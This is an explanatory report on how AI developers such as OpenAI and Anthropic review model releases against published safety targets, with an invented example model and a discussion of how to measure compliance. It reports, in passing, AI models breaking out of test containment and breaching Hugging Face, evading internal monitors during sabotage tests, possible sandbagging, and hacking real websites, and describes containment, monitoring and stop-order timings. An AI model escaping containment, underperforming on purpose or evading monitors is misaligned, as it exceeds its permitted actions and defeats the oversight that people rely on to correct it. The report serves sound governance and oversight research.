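# Internal safety review at AI developers: does stronger control make releases follow stated safety targets?

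## AI release decisions and the bodies that review them

Companies that build large AI models mostly decide for themselves when to release them. Since 2023, the leading developers have published safety targets, which are conditions that a model or its safeguards must meet before a given step, such as release. They have also appointed review bodies to check new models against these targets. A review body may be one officer, a group of senior staff or a committee of the board of directors. Research on review bodies belongs partly to AI safety and partly to the older study of how organisations get their executives to follow internal rules.

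### What a release decision settles

A release decision is a developer's choice about how much access to a model, if any, to give people outside the company. Developers usually give partial access to their most capable models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts access into six levels. A model can be fully closed, released in stages, hosted behind a website or app, or offered through an API, which lets other people's software send it requests. The developer can also let users download the model itself, and a fully open release adds the training data and code.

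These levels differ in how much control the developer keeps. A developer who hosts a model can watch how people use it and cut off their access. Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once strangers have copied them. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. In 2019, OpenAI completed a staged release of its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studying the risks between releases.

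Recent release decisions make finer distinctions than Solaiman's levels. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview to a set of partners to use in securing important software, as its *Project Glasswing* describes. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the company as saying it had no plan to make that model generally available. Two months later, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 went to everybody, with safeguards that pass risky queries to a weaker model, which happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company has kept this split for the successors.

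A hold is a decision to delay, restrict or cancel a release on safety grounds. In September 2026, OpenAI put a hold on GPT-6.1 Astra, withholding it from the public. The company's head of safety systems told reporters that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

A company can withhold a model from release while its own staff use it. OpenAI distinguishes research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Harm can occur well before external deployment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so a decision to withhold their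 release could not have prevented the breach.

### How a target works, with an invented model

Developers publish their targets in a safety framework, which also specifies who decides whether a model meets them. Most frameworks centre on a rule that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, its safeguards must reach a certain strength. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a framework should also commit the company to pause when it cannot make its safeguards that strong. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists commitments to halt development among the features that frameworks share in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

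Take an invented model, Kestrel, which writes software well and breaks into it well too. Suppose its developer has copied the cyber thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). (That is the text of April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way.) The framework deals only with severe harm, which it sets very high: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two cyber thresholds:

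- A model is at High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- A model is at Critical if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It is also at Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a bare statement of the goal.

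The developer tests a version of Kestrel that hardly ever refuses, and gives it the best tools available, to learn what a capable attacker could do with the model. It decided beforehand that success in 60% of a set of simulated break-ins would indicate High. Kestrel succeeds in 72%. (All of Kestrel's numbers are made up.) A score below 60% would have been weaker evidence that Kestrel was below High than it might seem, because people keep finding ways to get more ability out of a finished model. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. The review body looks at the score, asks whether the tests were sound, and concludes that Kestrel has reached High but not Critical.

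As a result, the developer needs security controls against theft of the weights while it is still developing the model. Before large-scale use inside the company, it needs safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted permissions, against harmful actions the model takes on its own. Before release, it needs to protect against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, using software to catch what the refusals miss, and limiting who gets access. If Kestrel had been at Critical, the April 2025 rule would have required the developer to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level.

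One way to show that safeguards are enough is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list the usual grounds: the model lacks the dangerous ability, controls would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Kestrel's test scores rule out the first ground, so its safety case has to rely on the controls.

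The review body then makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's rules, its leadership may accept or reject the recommendation, and going ahead against it is an override. Suppose all goes smoothly for Kestrel. The public gets a version that refuses hacking requests, forty security firms get a less restricted one, and the developer keeps the weights private.

When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, which reports what it tested, what it found and which safeguards it put in place. A good card includes unfavorable findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the card for GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. OpenAI published this on the day it released the model. With that timing, a system card helps outsiders judge a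 release decision afterwards but gives them little chance to influence it.

### Following a target and being safe

Suppose Kestrel's developer had set this target for release: the model must refuse at least 90% of a fixed set of disguised hacking requests. Kestrel refuses 92%, so the release follows the target. Now let an attacker rephrase a forbidden request ten times, and assume that each attempt has the same independent 8% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is

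$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 0.57.$$

The decision followed the target, and the safeguard fails a patient attacker more often than not. The developer met a poor target.

A release can also break the target and endanger hardly anyone, as would have happened if Kestrel had refused only 88% and the developer had offered it only to a dozen trusted hospitals. Evidence about whether a decision follows the target is therefore not automatically evidence about whether it is safe, or vice versa.

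Kestrel's arithmetic overstates the danger of any single weak safeguard, because real safeguards come in layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's tests with cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's refusals. The rate for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 59%. But OpenAI also runs classifiers on the traffic and applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky. An attacker has to get past those too, so the refusal rate alone does not measure how often attacks succeed.

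OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, not to reach 91.5%, and the company's own people judge what is sufficient. This kind of wording is common. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company will accept. The scores cover only the documents, and what a company does may be better or worse than what it has written down. Still, commitments this vague make compliance hard to study, because an outsider often cannot tell whether a company has kept them.

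### Internal control and the three lines

Internal control means the rules, checks and powers a company uses to make its staff and executives follow its policies. One common rule is that whoever requests a payment may not also approve it. Release review applies the same idea to models. The people who have spent a year building Kestrel, and whose bonuses may depend on it, should not be the only ones who judge whether it is ready to release.

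The standard way to divide up this work is the three lines of defence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how it would apply to AI companies. The first line is the teams that build and sell the product, and they also carry the first responsibility for its risks. The second line is the specialists in risk, who help those teams and also challenge them. Both lines are part of management. Internal audit is the third. It is a separate unit that checks, on behalf of the board, whether the company's risk management and controls work, and as Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, stresses, it is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. (People also use "internal audit" loosely for any check that a company runs on itself. That is a different thing.)

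OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a release review body, consists of leaders from across the company and sends its recommendations to the company's top executives. That makes it part of management and closest to the second line, however expert or stubborn its members are. The board's safety committee sits above all the lines because management answers to it. A company can have both bodies and still have no internal audit of its safety work. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit. Whether AI developers need internal audit depends on who their reviewers answer to.

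The exact origin of the three lines model is unclear. Schuett traces the first explicit mention to about 2003, in either British financial regulation or a paper from the same year. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and by 2015 it was widely used. In a survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

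The popularity of the three lines model is weak evidence that it reduces risk. Schuett looked for good studies of whether it does and found none. He did find some research on internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany. It found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, but the sample was small and perceived risk can differ from actual risk.

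The criticisms he collects are more concrete. The builders earn more from profit than from caution. The risk specialists are too close to them, often know less about the product, and may not notice that they see only what the builders choose to show them. When several groups share responsibility, they can all fail to take it. These criticisms come from other industries, mainly banking, but the same problems are easy to picture at an AI company, where the people who trained a new model understand it best.

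### How the review bodies came about

The first internal reviews of AI dealt mostly with ethical matters such as fairness and acceptable uses, and reviewers had no capability thresholds to apply. Google published AI principles in 2018 and began to review projects against them, and Microsoft had an advisory committee on AI ethics, known as Aether.

AI developers began publishing safety thresholds in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September. That autumn, OpenAI told the UK government's AI Safety Summit that it was setting up a team and a framework for catastrophic risks, and it published the framework in December (OpenAI, 2025). At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to a common set of safety commitments.

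Boards became involved at about the same time. On 28 May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee that would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions. Four directors led it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions were among those the committee would examine. Five senior technical staff were also members.

Legal duties concerning developers' safety frameworks date from 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. OpenAI responded with a second document,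 the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the legal obligations. Its Preparedness Framework remains in effect and may define catastrophic risk differently, so a single OpenAI release can now have to meet two sets of published conditions.

### The question

Would the release have been more likely to meet the safety target in place when the developer made its decision if the review body had had more authority, better information or more independence, or had been backed by stricter discipline?

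Reviewers can have two kinds of authority. Formal authority is the written right to decide on a release or stop it. Real authority is influence over what happens, which depends on the rules, what the reviewers know and who backs them. A committee that would never dare to use its veto has only formal authority, while an adviser with no vote has a lot of real authority if the chief executive always follows their advice. Independence concerns who appoints, pays and can remove the reviewers. Discipline concerns whether the company follows its own procedure and what happens to people who skip a step.

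The effect of a review is hard to judge because it depends on what the developer would have done without one. Kestrel had a refusal rate of 92%, above its target of 90%. The review made no difference if the engineers would have reached 92% anyway, but it caused the model to meet its target if they had meant to ship at 70% and the review body held the model until they fixed it. An outsider reading the system card would see 92% in both cases.

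## How a safety review runs at the main developers

OpenAI staff first decide whether a release needs a review. The company applies its Preparedness Framework to every frontier model it plans to release and to any agentic system (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) that goes well beyond earlier ones, even if only employees will use it. A new feature on an old model can also require a review. If the developer of Kestrel, the invented model from the previous section, followed these rules and later let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), Kestrel would need another review. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so the old safety reports would no longer apply.

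A smaller or retrained version of a model that stayed below High needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think it is much more capable than the original. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This is one of the few matters on which the group has the final say.

### From test results to a recommendation

Several teams supply the evidence for a safety review. In February 2025 OpenAI listed a preparedness team, which forecasts and measures dangerous abilities, and research teams that work on making models reliable and aligned with what people intend. Its platform safety teams write the usage policies and watch for misuse after a model is released. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), the preparedness team was to send its reports to both the advisory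 group and the company's leadership.

OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model. The company can repeat them for each release, and it adopted them because it now releases models more often. Each test has a preset score at which the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff send the advisory group a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that should change how a reader interprets them.

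The group can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive, which is slower and more expensive. In a deep dive, experts may attack the model by hand, or an outside organisation may run a laboratory study of how much the model helps people with biological work.

If Kestrel had scored 58% on its simulated break-ins, just below the 60% that indicates High, the group could have either closed the matter or asked for a deep dive under the framework. Models that score low on the automated tests therefore get the least scrutiny. This is sensible if the tests are good, but dangerous if a model can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model does this, OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

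Once a model reaches High, the group needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. Staff list the ways the release could lead to severe harm and the safeguards meant to prevent each one. They add evidence of how well those safeguards work, an estimate of the remaining risk, and any notable gaps in the information. Much of this can come from earlier releases, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards.

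The group weighs the two reports and what other companies have already released. Kestrel adds less danger if a rival's model with the same dangerous ability is already freely available. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI tells the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. If the members disagree, the chair can settle the group's position.

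This procedure depends more on judgment than the one OpenAI announced in 2023. The original rule, as MediaNama quoted it, allowed the company to release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with its safeguards on. In 2025 OpenAI called rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model a flawed approach, and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. There is a good argument for the change, since a model that refuses to answer will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and testers learn little from its score about what a patient attacker could get out of it. But an outsider could have checked a release against the 2023 rule by looking up one rating, and would now have to judge whether the group was right to call the remaining risk small enough.

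### Who has the final say at OpenAI

Suppose the advisory group recommends against releasing Kestrel. The recommendation goes to Leadership, which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can release Kestrel anyway. OpenAI also states that Leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by dragging out its review.

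The board is above the chief executive and may reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee has weaker written powers. It can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports.

In September 2024 OpenAI reorganised the committee as an independent one, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with three other members. Altman was no longer a member. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee then oversees launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Neither that announcement nor the framework clearly lets the committee stop a release by itself, and the framework gives the board the power to reverse a decision.

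MediaNama reported in 2023 that the board had a veto. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the advisory group recommends and management makes the final decision. Both accounts are consistent with the framework's text, but each describes only part of the process. Management's decision is final unless the board steps in, so a release approved by management goes ahead if the board does nothing. A later section covers how often boards and reviewers use such powers.

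A reversal also has to come in time. A week after Kestrel's launch, a reversal would still cut off access if OpenAI hosted the model, but not if it had released the weights. The committee's early briefing is therefore important, but it comes from the people whose decision the committee might want to reverse.

OpenAI has a stricter-sounding rule in its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal obligations. The framework's threshold for harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model until further safeguards reduce the risk. If it finds the risk acceptable, it must write down why, and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold. The advisory group's recommendations inform this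 justification. However, a company that wants to release a model can still persuade itself that the risk is acceptable.

The written justification may be the more useful part. If OpenAI had accepted Kestrel's risk on the assumption that attackers would need specialist skills to get around its refusals, a simple jailbreak spreading online two months later would show that the assumption had failed. Staff could see from the document that the decision had depended on that assumption, and reopen it. Without the document, they would have to reconstruct what the decision had depended on.

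OpenAI also records the reports the advisory group received, its decisions and its reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of these records, with limits for very sensitive material, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results for each category of risk, its reasons for releasing the model and, if the model is above High, its safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. It does not commit to publishing the group's recommendation, so readers of a system card may be unable to tell whether the chief executive followed it.

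Outsiders take part in the review mostly at the company's discretion. The group may ask for independent expert opinions, and OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. In November 2026 it also announced embedded assessors from four organisations, but researchers who spoke to the press thought the assessors' access was too narrow, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

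### Reviews before a model reaches the public

On 18 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI described how it now reviews models during research, internal deployment and external deployment. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections, taken together, are enough for what the model can do and access.

The protections change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend, so it relies heavily on containment. It trains frontier models without live internet access, in restricted environments on isolated virtual machines, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Containment is looser during internal deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, explains that employees can let a model use the wider internet and the company's Slack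 messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on monitoring it in real time. It has also built a "control room" that can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. This cutoff is part of the systems that run the models, so research teams don't have to build their own.

OpenAI was vaguer about who carries out these reviews. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI now places that committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The April 2025 framework was firmer, making the advisory group responsible for reviewing the relevant reports for each deployment within its scope.

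The two texts are consistent if the November sentence says "may" because only some of the decisions it covers need the group's attention. It covers decisions at all three stages, including many that never needed that attention, such as moving an experimental model from one test environment to another. On that reading, the group must still review releases. The sentence could also mean that the group's review has become optional, and an outsider cannot tell from the wording which is meant. The framework may not settle the question for long either, given the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August.

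OpenAI has been more specific about training. On 28 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called the safety case an "aspirational north star" and admitted that one for an AI model is hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

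Some of the guidelines are about evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of them:

- Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is under test, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- They should store records of what AI agents did in a form that nobody can alter, for instance in storage that allows writing only once.
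- The automated graders that score a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions there.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports OpenAI's proposal that several senior managers review the safety case for each training run, and that any one of them be able to veto the run. The reviewers would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The research managers in charge of a run would also be responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account.

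On paper, OpenAI's head of safety would have more power over a training run than the whole Safety Advisory Group has over a release. The head of safety could stop a run by refusing, but the chief executive can go ahead with a release even if the whole group opposes it. This is odd because fewer people are exposed to the model during training. One explanation is that the release rules date from April 2025, while the training guidelines came after the Hugging Face breach. The guidelines are also less firm. IT之家 describes them as recommendations that OpenAI has begun to apply and expects to adjust.

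The vetoes are a weaker check than their number suggests, because some of the people who hold them are research managers responsible for getting the model trained. In the three lines of defence model, these managers are in the first line. Linking their performance reviews to safety may make them more careful, but it could also make them reluctant to record incidents that would count against them.

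OpenAI has also changed what happens when nobody responds to an alert about a run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern. If the alert concerned a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone kept to the schedule, and longer if the people on duty hesitated. Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, so someone now has to act for the run to continue.

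Commentators disagree about how much safety cases can achieve. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought that full implementation would put developers "miles ahead" of where they were. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is more pessimistic. He criticizes a broader proposal that would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and to halt development if it cannot. He objects that blocking deployments comes too late and doesn't address other dangers, such as the theft of research ideas. He also argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In his view, reviewers would therefore have to rely on ad hoc judgment under heavy pressure to continue,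 and would approve dangerous models for release.

OpenAI's guidelines apply during training, which partly addresses the complaint about timing but not the one about evidence. If no one can say what a convincing safety case looks like, a manager has no clear standard for vetoing a run, and a manager who wants to approve it has no clear standard that the run could fail. The veto would still help in easier cases, such as a run whose containment has an obvious flaw.

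### Anthropic and the other developers

Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force from October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to ensure that the company follows the policy, decided together whether to go ahead with a model. Staff sent them a capability report when a model might have reached a threshold, and a safeguards report when it needed stronger protection. Before going ahead, the two had to share their decision and the reports with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

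Anthropic replaced those rules in February 2026. It built the new version around Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and what it is doing about them. It also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The table compares the older Anthropic rules with OpenAI's two procedures.

| | OpenAI: releases | OpenAI: training runs (September 2026 guidelines) | Anthropic: releases (2024–25 rules) |
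|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Research managers answer for the safety case | Staff who write the reports |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Several senior managers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can stop it | Chief executive; the board, by reversing the decision | Any one of the reviewing managers | Chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer, by withholding approval |
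| What staff must write down | Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report, the group's decision and reasons | Safety case, unalterable records of agents' actions | Capability report, safeguards report |
| What the company publishes | Test results, reasons for release, safeguards for models above High, with redactions | The guidelines themselves | Summaries of the reports |

Under the frameworks they published in 2025, other large developers also kept the release decision inside management. At Google DeepMind, a model that had reached a capability threshold could go on general release only if one of Google's internal governance bodies found its safety case adequate. At Microsoft, staff sent the test results and a recommendation to executive officers, who decided or delegated the decision. At Meta, a leadership team could approve the model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. xAI planned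 to name "risk owners" answerable for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but this does not establish who can refuse a release.

### How the written procedures score

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies that had published frameworks against 65 criteria. They weighted the criteria and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the supporting passage, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement, so readers can check any score against the quotation.

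Governance is the heading that bears on internal review. It covers who makes decisions, who advises and challenges them, audit, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and openness. The median company scored 20%. A hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 75%, and this gap of 55 percentage points is the widest of the four headings. For risk analysis, the median was 17% and the hypothetical company would have scored only 39%.

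The companies seem to have scored poorly on governance for a different reason than on analysis. No company has a good written method for estimating how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and the science may not exist yet. Appointing an executive risk officer requires no new science, and according to the study, other industries have done this kind of thing for decades. Yet the median score for having one was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for describing such a role in detail, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% each for mentioning something similar. Scores for internal audit were hardly better.

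METR lists accountability, in the form of internal and external oversight, among the elements that developers' safety policies have in common. However, Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development.

The scores are a limited guide to which company's review is strongest. The benchmark comes from an earlier framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos is also an author of the scoring study, so the companies were marked partly against one group's idea of good practice. Scoring a vague sentence also takes judgment. The study assesses whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. For example, OpenAI's framework states clearly that the chief executive decides, but this does not restrain the chief executive.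 Several of the documents have also changed since the study. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

A company can also have an excellent written procedure that its staff rush through. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its launches, left the company in 2026 and called its culture "broken". In an article quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he wrote that OpenAI was moving from launch to launch without the level of care he thought necessary. This is one former employee's opinion, and he does not identify a release that broke the framework. But his job put him close to the review, and scoring a written policy could not have revealed the problem he describes.

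## Measuring whether releases follow stated targets

A review body can fail by letting through a model that misses a target, or by holding a model that meets it. Measuring how well a review works therefore takes two rates:

- Of the candidate models that miss a target, what share does the developer release anyway?
- Of the candidates that meet the target, what share does the developer hold?

A review body could easily perfect either rate alone, by blocking every model for the first or approving every model for the second.

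A candidate is one version of a model, with a particular set of safeguards, that staff propose to release to a particular group of people. Suppose the target is a 90% refusal rate, and the review body sends Kestrel back at 70% and the engineers resubmit it at 92%. Those are two candidates, one that missed the target and was not released, and one that met it and was. Counting Kestrel only once, as a model that met its target, would leave out the review's effect.

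### The missing denominator

Two hypothetical developers each consider 20 candidates in a year. The first releases 2 of the 8 candidates that miss the target and holds 3 of the 12 that meet it, so both of its rates are 25%. The second has only 2 candidates that miss the target, and it releases both, along with all 18 that meet it.

An outsider sees only the releases. The first developer broke its target in 2 of 11 releases (18%) and the second in 2 of 20 (10%), so the second looks better, although its review blocked no models. The review may still have helped if engineers fixed their models early because they expected it to be strict, but an outsider would need test results from before the models were submitted to see this.

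Developers publish system cards for the models they release, but outsiders usually see no record of the others. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is a partial exception because it discusses Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 and has not run the full set of pre-release tests on it. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Anthropic may be keeping the model internal because it is specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up rivals. Outsiders therefore know that Model 2 exists but not whether to count it as a model that missed a target.

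Even complete records would cover few cases. If five candidates missed the target and the developer released none of them, the rate at which it releases such candidates could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate the chance of withholding all five is $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$.

People can also disagree about which candidates missed a target. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The claim could still be true, but if a target required a well-supported case that the risk was very low, the same model would meet it by Anthropic's assessment and miss it by METR's.

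### Four steps to stopping a release

Suppose Kestrel misses a target and its developer is about to release it. The review stops the release only if someone finds the problem, the problem reaches the review body, the body objects, and the objection holds. Give each step a probability, assuming that the steps before it have succeeded. With invented values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance of stopping the release is

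$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.168.$$

Out of 1,000 such releases, staff would fail to find the problem in 300. In another 140, someone would know about the problem but the review body would never hear of it. Reviewers would hear of it but raise no objection in 224 cases, and executives would overrule their objections in 168. The remaining 168 releases would be stopped. Each step fails at most half the time, but the developer would still release 83% of the candidates that miss the target.

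| | Found | Reaches the body | Draws an objection | Objection holds | Release stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.168 |
| Every problem found | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.240 |
| Perfect veto | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.336 |
| All four steps at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.656 |

A perfect veto, which no executive can override, doubles the chance of stopping the release. Perfecting any other single step helps less, because the last step was the weakest. But about two thirds of the bad releases still go out, since a veto has no effect when nobody finds the problem, nobody passes it on or nobody objects. Raising the chance of success at each of the four steps to 0.9 stops nearly twice as many releases as the perfect veto does.

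These comparisons assume that changing one step does not affect the others. But a veto might make staff less willing to report problems, or make reviewers more willing to object because they expect to win. Reviewers could also raise the third step to 1 by objecting to everything, but they would then also hold back every model that met its target.

The first step can fail on a large scale. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, with three incidents of hacking real websites, and that Anthropic noticed only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Until then, even a review body with an absolute veto would have had no known problem to act on.

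### Which version of the target

Suppose a developer has released nine models. All nine (100%) meet the safety target on its website today, but only six (67%) meet an earlier version of that target.

The correct figure depends on when the developer loosened its target. If the earlier target still applied when the developer released the other three models, it broke that target three times. If it had already loosened the target, all nine releases complied, and the decision to examine is the one to loosen the target, which a later section covers.

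Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished a round three days late. The next version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, which is a reasonable motive. But anyone who checked the 2024 tests against the newer policy would find no delay.

Researchers need a dated copy of every version of a developer's safety policy. Anthropic's policy page lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 and marks the changes in four of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a ninth version, numbered 3.4 and in force from 8 July. Stelling and colleagues warn that when a company publishes no change log and gives no reasons for its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weakening.

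Researchers must also choose which document to measure releases against. Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps a separate framework for its legal obligations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Researchers therefore need to state the document as well as the date when they report a compliance figure.

### Separating the effect of review from other causes

A developer whose released models have all met its stated safety targets might have a strong review body, or it might be careful regardless of review. Researchers could test this by comparing the developer's release decisions before and after it strengthened its review. However, developers tend to strengthen review just after something has gone wrong, and the incident itself might also make them more careful.

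Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's response to its 2026 incidents. Anthropic expanded its monitoring of AI agents in internal use and asked every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. If its releases follow its targets more closely next year, the new controls may be the reason, but so may the alarm the incidents caused. A more ordinary year also tends to follow an unusually bad one, whatever the company does.

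Other factors that affect compliance also change over the same period. The threat of fines under California's SB-53 could improve compliance even if the review body did not change, and a rival's launch could worsen it. More capable models reach more thresholds and face stricter targets, so more candidates can miss their targets even if the review gets no worse.

A comparison inside one company could remove some of these confounders. Suppose a developer strengthens its review of biological risks in January but leaves its review of cyber risks alone until the following year. Among candidates that miss a biological target, the share released falls from 40% to 15%. For cyber targets it falls from 40% to 30%. If law, competition and public alarm affected both about equally, they account for 10 percentage points of the fall, and the estimated effect of the stronger review is

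$$(40 - 15) - (40 - 30) = 15 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two rates would otherwise have moved together, which would be wrong if, for example, a cyberattack made executives nervous about cyber risks in particular. It would also need far more candidates than one developer is likely to produce in a year.

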